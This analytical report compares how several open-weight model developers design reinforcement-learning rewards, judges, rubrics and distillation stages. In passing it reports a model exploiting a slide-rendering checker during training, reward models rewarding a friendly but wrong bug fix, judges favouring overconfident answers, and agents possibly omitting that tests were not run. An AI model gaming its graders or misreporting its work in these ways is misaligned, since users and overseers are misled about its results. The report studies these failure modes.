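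The program applies eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and up to five kinds of hard constraint, such as a budget or a ban on flights. For each of the two sets, it calculates the share of checks that the plan passes and whether the plan passes all of them. A plan succeeds only if it passes everything. The researchers built four rewards from these scores:

- **Sum:** all the scores added together, including the shares.
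- **Macro:** a point for passing every commonsense rule, a point for meeting every hard constraint, and a point for success.
- **Success:** 1 for a plan that passes everything, otherwise 0.
- **Curriculum:** the sum reward at the start of training, moving to the success reward later.

A plan that follows seven of the eight commonsense rules and meets three of the four hard constraints earns 0.875 + 0.75 = 1.625 under the sum reward and 0 under the macro and success rewards. If the plan also follows the eighth commonsense rule, the sum reward rises to 2.75, which includes an extra point for following all eight. The macro reward rises to 1, and the success reward stays at 0.

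The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful trajectories from a DeepSeek model, then ran GRPO on 1,000 synthetic requests with eight attempts per request. They also tested the models on general knowledge questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The table shows the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test requests and the largest model's average score on the knowledge questions.

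| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Sum | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Macro | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on the size of the model and that rewarding success alone is never the best choice. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because reinforcement learning with any of the rewards added at least 23 points, while the choice of reward changed the result by less than 6. Rewarding success alone came within 1.1 points of the best reward at the smallest model size and within 1.9 at the largest. With 1,000 test requests, gaps of that size could be due to chance. A developer who uses a strict pass-or-fail reward doesn't seem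 to lose much, at least after fine-tuning has taught the model to succeed some of the time.

More surprisingly, the sum reward, which gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best travel plans, lowered its score on knowledge questions by about 5 points. Wu and colleagues think the reward's density made the model overfit to the travel task. Density can't be the whole explanation, because the success reward, the sparsest of the four, also lowered the score by about 3 points, while the macro reward raised it slightly.

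The mix of tasks made a larger difference than the reward. In a separate test, the researchers trained the 3-billion model with the curriculum reward on different sets of 1,000 requests. Its success rate was 25.9% after training on only hard requests, 45.3% on only easy ones, and 49.9% on a mixture. The model so rarely produced a successful plan for hard requests that it had little to learn from. DeepSeek's filter, which requires one success in 100 attempts, could admit many tasks of this kind, although a much larger model may cope better with them.

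The researchers also made tool calls fail at random during training. A 5% failure rate hardly changed the model's final success rate, but a 10% failure rate lowered it noticeably. They tested the models with working tools, so the drop reflects what the models learned. Developers who add failures on purpose, as Moonshot did in K2's simulator, may therefore need to keep them fairly rare, though the result may not apply to K2, which learned from its simulator by imitation.

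GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in these experiments. Wu and colleagues say they don't know whether their advice holds at that scale.

### Slides without a right answer

For GLM-5, Zhipu extended partial credit to a task that has no correct answer. The agent makes presentation slides in HTML, the code behind web pages, and the reward combines measurements at three levels.

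The lowest level applies to the code itself. Rules based on design principles cover position, spacing, colour and typography, and the code must be valid. Zhipu also detects duplicate images and images the model made up.

At the next level, a program displays the slide and measures the result, including the width, height and outline of each element. The code alone often doesn't determine how much space text will take. If a slide is 900 pixels high and a text box starts 700 pixels from the top, the code looks fine, but a paragraph 300 pixels high runs off the bottom. Zhipu had to repair this program during training because the model found ways to exploit it.

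The top level concerns how the slide looks as a whole. Zhipu gives one example, the detection of abnormal patterns of white space.

Zhipu then used the same reward functions as filters. It generated several versions of a presentation, kept the best, and fine-tuned the model on those. If a good presentation had only a few faulty pages, Zhipu left those out and trained on the rest.

The share of pages with the correct 16:9 shape rose from 40% to 92%. People preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's 60% of the time for content, 57.5% for layout, 65% for appearance and 67.5% overall. The comparisons reflect everything that changed between the two models, so these preferences can't be attributed to the slide rewards alone. Zhipu doesn't give the number of comparisons, but all four percentages fit a sample as small as 40, in which 57.5% would mean 23 wins against 17. The rewards Zhipu describes also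 concern how the slides look, so a tidy slide with a false sales figure could score as well as an equally tidy slide with the right figure.

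## Where do human preferences still enter?

GLM-5's slide rewards encode human taste in a program that checks for the kind of white space someone decided looks wrong. This approach doesn't work for most of what people ask a chat model. There is no test suite for advice about a leaking washing machine or a speech for a colleague's retirement, and two good answers to either request may have little in common.

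Developers train models on general requests as well as on agent tasks. In the reports on GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, human preferences mostly influence the general training, and rarely directly. A reward model may predict them from earlier comparisons, or a judge may apply a rubric that someone wrote with them in mind. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot also used judgements of this kind to reward agents.

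### Annotators' comparisons in GLM-4.5

Zhipu's method for GLM-4.5 is the closest to the older way of training chat models. The broadest part of the general training used about 5,000 prompts, according to *GLM-4.5*. Zhipu balanced them across 7 main categories, divided into 33 subcategories and then 139 narrower ones, which averaged about 36 prompts each. DeepSeek, by comparison, used about 50,000 search questions to train V3.2. Prompt counts are only a rough guide to influence, though, because a policy can attempt the same prompt many times, and Zhipu doesn't say how long this training lasted.

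The reward combines feedback from people and from a model. Annotators compared model answers and chose the better one based on criteria such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Zhipu trained a preference reward model on their choices. For the model feedback, Zhipu wrote separate scoring rubrics for prompts with and without a correct answer.

The two kinds of feedback miss different things. If one answer keeps to the requested length but gets a date wrong, and another is accurate but too long, an annotator has to weigh the faults and give a single label, which doesn't show which fault mattered. A rubric can score length and accuracy separately, but it leaves out anything its writer didn't think of. Zhipu says that merging the two makes the reward more reliable. This is plausible, but Zhipu gives no formula for the merger and no comparison with either kind of feedback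 alone.

Zhipu also trained GLM-4.5 to follow complicated instructions. It defined 7 major and 151 minor types of constraint, such as content and formatting, and collected difficult instructions for each type. The reward combines fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model. For example, if a landlord wants a letter of under 120 words that sounds firm without threatening the tenant, a rule can check the length, but assessing the tone requires a model. Zhipu doesn't say which grader handles which constraints.

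When Zhipu ran only this training, the policy's score on an instruction-following benchmark rose along with the reward. This is useful evidence that the graders measured more than their own quirks, but it doesn't show how much the trained reward model added to the rules.

Some faults people dislike are too rare for ordinary training to correct. GLM-4.5 sometimes mixed languages, repeated itself or made formatting mistakes, often in less than 1% of its outputs. At a rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no fault to penalize. Zhipu therefore collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger these faults and applied the penalties there.

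Reward models also selected training examples. When Zhipu collected answers from its expert models to fine-tune the final GLM-4.5, it used reward models to filter the answers to subjective questions. If those reward models included the one trained on annotators' choices, the same preferences influenced the released model twice, as a reward for an expert and as a filter on the answers the final model imitated.

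### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Moonshot gave much of the annotators' role to K2 itself, using a method Bai and colleagues call a "self-critique rubric reward". K2 writes several answers to a general request, then acts as the critic, comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranking them. These rankings determine the reward, so training makes the higher-ranked answers more likely. Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of open-source preference datasets and its own, and continues to train it on tasks whose results can be checked.

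People's judgements enter through the preference datasets and the rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants its assistant to have. Prescriptive rubrics forbid particular tricks that could sway a judge. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for specific kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some rubrics mandatory, but K2, as the critic, can still weigh them against its "internal priors", presumably the preferences it already has. So even an outsider with the full set of rubrics couldn't work out exactly which answer would win.

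Moonshot published the core and prescriptive rubrics, but not the ones its data team wrote for specific instructions:

| Rubric | Kind | What it asks for or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | A concise answer that fully meets the request, with no unnecessary lists, and a single clear choice when the user expects one |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Natural, coherent dialogue with relevant observations, a suitable tone and sparing use of follow-up questions |
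| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Attention to the task, without flattery or remarks about the question itself |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | No compliment to the user or the question at the start |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | No explanation of why the answer is good or how it meets the request |

The ban on justification makes sense for a model-based judge. If an answer ends by claiming that it has covered every relevant factor, the judge may accept the claim without checking it. The ban still allows K2 to describe what its answer contains.

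The five published rubrics cover K2's manner more than its accuracy, and none directly assesses whether an answer is true. "Grounded" here means a neutral, task-focused tone. The critic may still rank true answers higher because it was trained on preference data and checkable tasks, and Moonshot lists factuality among the qualities it wants the method to improve.

### Why confident answers may win

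Bai and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect, the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. They say this is because the prescriptive rules forbid disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the rubrics reward direct, decisive answers when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation.

However, the published prescriptive rules cover only praise and justification, and do not ban hedging. Either the list is incomplete or Moonshot interprets one of the rules more broadly than its wording suggests.

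An invented example shows how the side effect could work. A user asks whether to repair or replace an eleven-year-old washing machine that leaks, and K2 writes four answers:

- **Confident:** Replace it, because a machine that old will soon need more repairs.
- **Hedged:** Probably replace it, but this could be wrong, because a worn door seal would be cheap to fix.
- **Flattering:** What a great question! Replace it.
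- **Self-praising:** Replace it. This advice takes everything into account.

Moonshot doesn't explain how it turns a ranking into a number. A simple method would be to use the share of comparisons that each answer wins. With a critic that dislikes hedging, but dislikes flattery and self-praise more, the results could be:

| Answer | Comparisons won | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 of 3 | 1 | +0.50 |
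| Hedged | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Flattering | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| Self-praising | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.50 |

The hedged answer comes second, even though it is the only one that mentions the door seal, which could save the user hundreds of euros. Training still makes it more likely at this point. But once K2 has stopped flattering users and praising itself, a group may consist of three confident answers and one hedged one. The hedged answer then loses every comparison and gets an advantage of −0.50. A mild bias against hedging can therefore have a much stronger effect once training has removed the worse faults.

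A ranking also always puts one answer first, so a high reward doesn't show that an answer was any good. If all four answers about the washing machine are bad, the least bad one still gets +0.50 under this method.

Bai and colleagues say that K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result, but they don't say how often. They add that later versions of the method may treat uncertainty more carefully. Overstated certainty could matter for agents even if the critic never scores their work. A model that has learned to leave out disclaimers when it gives advice may also leave out ones the user needs from an agent, such as "I changed the code but couldn't run the tests."

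### A judge for unsupported claims

Another of K2's judges discourages unfounded confidence, at least about facts. Moonshot trained it to check a response sentence by sentence for factual claims without supporting evidence in the context, which is the text K2 has been given, such as a document or a tool's reply. The judge then serves as a reward model. If K2 told the user that the washing machine's motor was failing, and nobody had mentioned the motor, the judge should flag the claim. It would be less likely to flag "replace it", which is advice and not a factual claim.

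Bai and colleagues say that faithfulness of this kind is essential when a model uses tools over several turns or works in an open environment. An agent that invents a search result can act on it for the next twenty steps. They don't explain how they labelled the sentences used to train the judge, so it isn't clear whether people or another model decided what counted as support.

K2 does well on three benchmarks of faithfulness to a source. The table shows percentages, and higher is better.

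| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 88.5 | 68.3 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| HHEM | 98.9 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| FaithJudge | 92.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 93.2 |

Moonshot modelled its judge on the evaluation framework behind FACTS Grounding, so K2's score on that benchmark may partly reflect training against a similar grader. But K2 also beats DeepSeek-V3 by about 10 points on HHEM and 9 on FaithJudge, which use different judge models. K2 was probably more faithful to its sources than a typical open model of the time, but we can't tell how much the judge contributed without K2's scores from before the training.

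The judge can flag a claim that the context doesn't support, but many of the questions people ask come with no source. A model that is faithful to its sources can still get these questions wrong. K2 answered only 31.0% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

### Do checkable tasks make a better judge of taste?

Moonshot's most ambitious claim about the critic is that practice on checkable tasks improves its judgement of answers that nobody can check. Bai and colleagues don't report a direct test of this, which would compare the critic's choices with people's before and after the updates, on pairs of answers the critic hadn't seen. They also don't report training two copies of K2, one with an updated critic and one with a fixed critic, and asking people which copy's answers they preferred.

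The finished model's scores are consistent with the claim, since K2 did best relative to its rivals on creative writing, a kind of task where the critic supplied the reward. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, K2 had a win rate of 85.0%, against 72.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. On the benchmark's hard prompts, K2's win rate was 54.5% and Claude Opus 4's was 59.7%.

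As with R1, though, some of a high Arena-Hard score may come from training to score well with a model judge. Human votes are better evidence that K2's answers were good. On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, after more than 3,000 votes. That ranking makes it unlikely that K2 had only learned to get high scores from model judges. It doesn't show that the checkable tasks helped, because the preference data and the rubrics could have produced the same result with a fixed critic.

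Zhipu has some evidence that judging whether something works and judging whether it looks good are separate skills. To evaluate the websites that GLM-5 builds, it used an agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, that clicks through each site and decides whether it meets each item on a checklist. *GLM-5* reports that the agent agreed with human experts on 94% of 130 items. Most of the roughly eight disagreements were about visual quality rather than whether the site worked.

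This result suggests that a judge can be reliable about whether a button works but less reliable about whether the page looks good. It doesn't refute the claim, because there were only eight disagreements and the agent hadn't been through anything like Moonshot's updates.

Partial transfer seems most likely, with more benefit for judging reasoning than for judging creativity.

The updates might also help the critic keep up with K2's new habits as they develop, since the attempts come from the current policy. If K2 starts to present wrong answers to maths problems in a persuasive new style, the critic can learn not to favour that style. Like the rest of the method, this would not help with a bad habit that appears only in poems, because that habit would never come up in a maths problem.

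### A separate rubric for each request

In DeepSeek-V3.2's training, a generative reward model scores answers to general requests, using a separate rubric for each request. K2's core rubrics describe qualities that suit almost any conversation, while a rubric for a single request can also describe what the answer should contain. A rubric for the washing-machine question could require the answer to consider where the leak comes from. Only the hedged answer would meet this criterion, so the preference for confidence could disappear or even reverse.

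The weakness is that the rubric's writer has to know what a good answer contains. If the writer doesn't think of the door seal, the judge probably won't reward an answer for mentioning it. A general rubric avoids this problem by not specifying content.

DeepSeek doesn't say who writes the rubrics. If people do, the method brings in a great deal of human judgement, one request at a time. If a language model does, people's preferences enter only through what that model has learned about them. DeepSeek calls this part of the training "human alignment", but its description of V3.2's rewards doesn't mention people comparing answers. The helpfulness reward in DeepSeek-R1's last stage had already used a model's comparisons instead of people's.

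### Three imperfect graders and some human writing

Zhipu stated the goals of general training more explicitly for GLM-5. Correctness comes first, because a polished answer that is wrong can mislead the user. It means avoiding factual errors, faulty logic and ignored instructions. The second goal is "emotional intelligence", meaning answers that are empathetic, insightful and close to natural human communication. The third is quality in particular kinds of work, such as translation, role-playing and writing.

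No single grader could cover all of that, so Zhipu combined three kinds and described the faults of each:

| Grader | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Precise and easy to interpret | Cover only what a fixed rule can express |
| Outcome reward models | Steady scores and efficient training | The policy can exploit superficial patterns |
| Generative reward models | Harder to exploit in this way | Scores vary more |

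An outcome reward model here is a trained model that scores a response, whereas the outcome rewards that coding agents get come from tests. Zhipu doesn't say whether it trained these models on people's comparisons, as it did the preference reward model for GLM-4.5.

Roughly, a generative reward model's errors vary from one run to the next, while an outcome reward model repeats the same error. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. If a generative reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true value, it ranks the better answer higher only about 64% of the time. Averaging four scores for each answer raises this to about 76%, and averaging sixteen raises it to about 92%. Now suppose an outcome reward model always adds 0.2 for bullet points, and only the worse answer has them. It would score that answer 0.7, above the better answer's 0.6. Averaging sixteen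 of its scores would not change the ranking, and the policy would soon use bullet points everywhere.

Zhipu doesn't say that it averages verdicts, and it gives no measurements showing that generative reward models are harder to exploit. The claim is reasonable for simple patterns like bullet points, since a judge that writes out its reasons may detect poor content. But it could still have consistent biases, such as a tendency to accept confident answers as correct, which averaging more verdicts wouldn't remove.

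GLM-5's general training also uses answers written by human experts. Zhipu found that models trained only on model-written responses drift towards a recognizable, often wordy and formulaic style, so it added the experts' answers as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". The experts don't have to explain or rate anything. They can show restraint by writing a good condolence letter, for example, without having to define it as a criterion.

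How the anchors work is less clear. Zhipu says that it exposes the model to them. This could mean that a grader compares the model's answers with the anchors, or that the model imitates them, in which case they aren't rewards.

Moonshot explains a similar measure in K2's training more clearly. It adds hand-selected, high-quality examples to the reinforcement learning objective, so K2 keeps practising imitation while it learns from rewards. The main purpose is to keep K2 from forgetting valuable material and from overfitting to a limited set of tasks. Moonshot doesn't say who wrote the examples.

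People also choose what the models practise on. Moonshot's experts wrote complicated instructions and rubrics for K2. For K2's safety training, people wrote prompts about risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then disguised these prompts, for example as fiction or academic discussion, another responded, and a judge used a task-specific rubric to decide whether the attack had succeeded. Zhipu used both people and automatic filters to select GLM-5's role-playing examples, and the criteria included creativity and consistency over long conversations.

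### Do preferences reach the agents' own work?

The friendly but wrong bug fix at the start of this report showed how a preference model that sees only the reply can reward bad work. Developers could avoid this by keeping preference rewards away from agent tasks, or by letting the judge see more of what the agent did. The five reports describe different choices:

| Model | Human judgement in general training | Preference-style rewards for agent tasks |
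|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Annotators' comparisons | None described |
| Kimi K2 | Preference datasets and written rubrics | None described, though the faithfulness judge is meant to help with tool use |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A rubric for each request, author not stated | Rubrics for some search requests |
| GLM-5 | Answers written by experts | Design rules for slides |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rubrics based on Moonshot's values | Generative reward models for several kinds of agent |

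GLM-4.5 most clearly separates human preferences from task completion. Even when a judge reads a whole trajectory, it decides only whether the agent completed the task. An agent that books the right swimming lesson after five irritating questions gets the same reward of 1 as an agent that books it after one question, so the reward doesn't reflect which agent a user would prefer.

K2.5 differs most from this. Its predecessor, K2, used the self-critic for open-ended answers. According to *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot applied generative reward models to chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts. These models supplement the verified rewards with graded scores for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, suitable level of detail, strict instruction following and the appearance of the agent's output. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of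 task, and the models judge tasks with images as well as text.

One benefit is that the policy can keep learning from tasks it already solves. Suppose four coding agents all pass the tests, a judge rates their work 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the developer adds a fifth of each rating to the reward. The advantages, which would otherwise all be zero, become +0.06, 0, 0 and −0.06, and the policy moves towards the work the judge rated highest. This could encourage some of the qualities that tests miss, but Moonshot's list of values doesn't include maintainable code, so it is unclear whether K2.5's judges reward it.

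Moonshot writes that it uses these judges across "agentic behaviors and multimodal trajectories", which suggests their input includes more than the final message. But most of the qualities Moonshot names concern what the user receives. A judge can assess the look of a web page without any record of how the agent made it. Moonshot's description doesn't specify whether the judge gets every tool call, a summary or only the finished product, and it doesn't compare K2.5 with a version trained without the judges.

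DeepSeek uses rubrics to reward agent work on search requests, but it doesn't say whether any of the criteria concern the search itself.

None of the five reports describes a preference reward model trained on people's comparisons of whole agent trajectories. One reason may be the time these comparisons take. An annotator can compare two paragraphs of advice in a minute or two, but two coding trajectories might each contain 200 rounds of commands and test results. Most people would skip to the end and compare the final messages, and a reward model trained on those comparisons would again give a higher score to the friendly agent, even though it blamed the wrong function.

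Comparisons of whole trajectories would still capture things that no test or final message shows. People may care whether an agent asked before it deleted a folder, or whether it looked at files that had nothing to do with the task. A developer can write rules for some of this behaviour and list more of it in a rubric, but only if someone has thought of it in advance.

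## How are the separate rewards combined in one model?

A released model has to fix bugs, search the web and give advice, and its developer uses a different grader for each. Developers combine these rewards mostly by choosing which tasks the model trains on and in what order. They rarely add the graders' scores together. For example, tests score a bug fix, a judge scores a letter, and both rewards are used to update the same weights.

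The scale of each score still matters, even though GRPO compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. If a judge gives four letters 7, 6, 6 and 5 out of 10, subtracting the mean of 6 gives advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. The top letter's advantage is larger than the +0.75 that a single successful bug fix earns in a group of four. If the same judge marked out of 1 instead, the advantages would be a tenth as large, and so would the judge's influence on training.

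Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this effect, because the best letter then gets about +1.41 on either scale. Zhipu uses this division in the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* but not in the agent stage, and DeepSeek doesn't use it for V3.2. Without the division, the choice of scale also determines how strongly each kind of task affects the model.

### One stage or several?

If a developer trains a model on maths first and on conversation afterwards, the second stage doesn't penalize changes that improve conversation but damage maths. Researchers call the resulting loss of maths ability catastrophic forgetting.

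An experiment in *GLM-4.5* suggests that lost skills can be hard to recover. Zhipu started with a model already fine-tuned to write responses of up to 64,000 tokens. In one reinforcement learning run, Zhipu capped responses at a shorter length and raised the cap in steps. The model's performance dropped early and never fully recovered, even when the cap reached 64,000 tokens. A run that allowed 64,000 tokens throughout did better. The model was small, and the stages differed in length limits rather than rewards, but training on a different reward could make a model lose a skill in the same way.

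DeepSeek mixes reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage of V3.2's training. It says in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that this balances the domains and avoids the forgetting that comes with several stages. The argument makes sense, since a change that damages maths immediately lowers the rewards for maths, but DeepSeek gives no comparison to support it. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2 on all its tasks in one joint stage. Bai and colleagues say that a primary challenge of this approach is achieving consistent improvement across every domain.

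The argument for separate training is that different tasks can push a model towards different behaviour. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes the training signals for software engineering, web design and terminal work as "often conflicting". The model may not be open-weight, since Kuaishou offers it through a product page, but its training is a useful comparison.

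Rewards for different kinds of task don't always conflict. *Kimi K2.5* reports that when Moonshot trained the model on tasks that require looking at images, its scores on text-only benchmarks rose too, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond. But both the image tasks and these benchmarks have checkable answers, so the result is little evidence of what happens when rewards from tests are mixed with rewards from judgements of taste.

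Most of the developers combine the two approaches by training specialists separately and then merging them:

| Model | What the developer trains first | How the skills come together | Rewards during or after the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Experts in reasoning, agent work and chat | Fine-tuning on the experts' outputs | General training |
| Kimi K2 | Specialized in-house models | Fine-tuning on outputs from these and an older Kimi model | One joint stage |
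| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Specialists in six domains, plus writing and question answering | Fine-tuning on the specialists' outputs | One mixed stage |
| GLM-5 | One model, in reasoning, agent and general stages | Earlier versions of the model act as teachers | None in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Experts in areas such as maths, coding and agent work | The experts act as teachers | None described |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | Experts in five areas | The experts act as teachers | Environment success, alongside the teachers |

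### Merging specialists through their answers

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each specialist starts from the same base model and goes through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trains the final model to imitate examples that the specialists generate.

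DeepSeek reports that imitation alone brings a model to just below the specialists' level, and that the mixed stage closes the gap. A passing test can therefore affect V3.2 twice, first by shaping the specialist whose work V3.2 imitates and later by rewarding V3.2's own attempts.

Zhipu merged GLM-4.5's three experts in a similar way. It also used the fine-tuning examples to teach the model when to reason at length. It balanced examples with full reasoning against examples with none, so that one model could work through a proof and still reply quickly to small talk.

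For agent tasks, where reinforcement learning is slow, Zhipu also used distillation within an expert's training:

1. It trained the cold-start model with reinforcement learning for a set number of steps or until progress stalled.
2. It replaced the original cold-start examples with responses from the improved model, and fine-tuned a better starting model on them.
3. It resumed reinforcement learning from there, with harder tasks.

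The new starting model can solve some tasks that the old one always failed, so more groups contain both successes and failures. Zhipu also has evidence from mathematics that harder tasks help later in training. A small model kept improving on AIME 2024 after switching to problems it had failed in all eight attempts but could solve at least once in 512, while a model that stayed with moderately difficult problems stopped improving.

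In the second step, the rewards survive only as examples, without the failed attempts that taught the agent what to avoid.

Imitation has another weakness, known as exposure bias. If an expert always opens the right file first, its examples never show how to recover from opening the wrong one, which a weaker student will often need to do. A developer can avoid this by letting the student make its own attempts and having the expert assess them.

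### Merging specialists through their probabilities

In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. GLM-5's last stage uses this formula, in place of the advantage that a reward would normally supply:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student is fixing the empty-basket bug from the start of this report, and three of its tokens have these probabilities:

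| What the token begins | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to open `average_discount` | 0.2 | 0.6 | +1.10 |
| A catch-all rule around the checkout | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| A final message to the user | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

A reward from the tests would give all three tokens the same advantage, while the teacher's probabilities show which steps to encourage. Training the student this way also doesn't require a group of attempts to compare, so Zhipu uses one attempt per prompt in this stage, down from 32 in the reasoning stage.

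The formula doesn't include test results, so training makes a correct fix less likely if the teacher would rarely write it, and may reinforce a faulty fix if the teacher assigns it a high probability. The original rewards affect the student only through the teacher, and the student can inherit any bad habits those rewards produced.

Zhipu uses the final checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and takes prompts from those teachers' training sets. It does this to recover skills that later training has weakened. In its overview, Zhipu says it used this kind of distillation throughout the pipeline, but in the detailed account it describes distillation as the final stage.

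In that account, Zhipu lists fine-tuning, reasoning and general training as the sources of the skills to recover, but not the agent stage, and doesn't explain why. Perhaps the agent skills survived general training well enough, or long agent trajectories would have required too much compute in the final stage. If the agent checkpoint wasn't a teacher, the coding and search rewards influence GLM-5 mainly through what remained in its weights after the agent stage.

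*DeepSeek-V4* relies even more on teachers. DeepSeek merges its experts by on-policy distillation and doesn't describe a mixed stage of reinforcement learning like V3.2's.

The student minimizes a quantity called the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far its probabilities are from the teacher's:

reverse KL divergence = average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

The average is over the tokens the student might write, weighted by how likely it is to write them. GLM-5's formula estimates the negative of this average from the one token the student actually wrote.

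For example, suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. GLM-5's formula gives an advantage of 0, −1.10 or +0.69, depending on which token the student generates. This single-token estimate is right on average but noisy, while comparing all three tokens gives the exact divergence, about 0.19.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek compares the model's probabilities with the teacher's for every token in the vocabulary. The survey suggests that ignoring alternative tokens may do more damage when a model learns from many specialists than when it learns from one teacher on short outputs. This is a plausible argument, not an experimental finding. The full comparison takes extra engineering. DeepSeek loads each teacher's weights only when needed and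 stores an intermediate result that it can use to reconstruct the teacher's probabilities.

Kuaishou avoids the full comparison for KAT-Coder-V2 because of the computation it requires, but keeps the environment's reward. For each task, the best-performing expert acts as the teacher, and the student learns from that expert's probabilities and from whether its own attempt succeeded. If the student passes the tests with a fix the teacher would rarely write, the reward for passing can at least partly offset the penalty for departing from the teacher.

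*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* calls this merger "lossless" in its introduction, but its method section says merging inevitably makes the model slightly worse than the separate experts, because one set of weights has limited capacity and the domains interfere with each other. The second account is more believable, and it fits DeepSeek's finding that V3.2 fell slightly short of its specialists until it had more reinforcement learning.

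### What do DeepSeek's task counts show?

DeepSeek gives the number of tasks of each kind in V3.2's agent training. The total is 85,267.

| Kind of task | Number | Share | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59.0% | Real | Synthetic |
| Coding | 24,667 | 28.9% | Real | Extracted from existing material |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 6.9% | Real | Extracted from existing material |
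| General | 4,417 | 5.2% | Synthetic | Synthetic |

In the code-interpreter tasks, the model solves problems in mathematics, logic and data science by writing and running code in a Jupyter notebook. DeepSeek says none of the prompts came from actual user interactions.

A developer can sample some tasks in a pool more often than others, so the task counts for V3.2 don't show that search had twice as much influence on the model as coding. Zhipu's system for GLM-5 can even change the sampling ratios automatically during training. DeepSeek's table also leaves out the reasoning problems and general requests that are in the same mixed stage as the agent tasks.

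Difficulty also affects how many useful groups each kind of task supplies, meaning groups that contain both successes and failures. If the policy attempted each task in a group of eight, solving search questions 5% of the time and coding tasks 50% of the time, about 34% of the search groups and 99% of the coding groups would be useful. Search would then supply about 16,900 useful groups and coding about 24,500, even though there are twice as many search questions.

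The length of attempts can also change the balance, depending on how the algorithm averages over tokens. DeepSeek's formula for V3.2 first averages within each attempt, so a long attempt has the same total weight as a short one. Moonshot's formula for K2.5 divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so an attempt with 50,000 tokens has 50 times the weight of one with 1,000. Under that formula, a few long coding tasks could outweigh many short questions.

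The counts are better evidence of which tasks DeepSeek could produce in large numbers. An agent can write search questions automatically, but every coding task needs working tests and a project that builds.

### What else do developers add to task success?

Within a single task, developers do sometimes add terms together. K2.5's judges, for example, add scores for quality to verified results. Other terms concern the length or language of a response, or how an agent divides its work:

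| Model | Added term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Penalty for exceeding a token budget | Outside reasoning tasks, longer responses often aren't worth their cost |
| Kimi K2 | Imitation of hand-selected examples | Prevents forgetting and overfitting |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Length penalty | Reduces cost and delay |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Language-consistency reward | Makes reasoning easier to read, as DeepSeek explained for R1 |
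| Kimi K2.5 | Token budget that applies only some of the time | Saves tokens without teaching the model to cut its reasoning short |
| Kimi K2.5 | Temporary rewards for using sub-agents | Teach the model to divide work usefully |

K2's imitation term isn't a reward, because it doesn't score an attempt.

#### Length

Even a small length penalty can affect training when every attempt gets the same main reward. Suppose four attempts all fail, and the developer subtracts 0.1 from the two longest. The rewards are −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0, so the short failures get an advantage of +0.05 and the long ones −0.05. This trains the policy only to make shorter attempts at a task it can't yet solve.

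DeepSeek's results suggest that limiting length also limits performance. It trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale with a weaker length penalty. The figures in brackets are average output tokens, in thousands:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16) | 96.0% (23) |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% (19) | 99.2% (27) |
| Codeforces rating | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |

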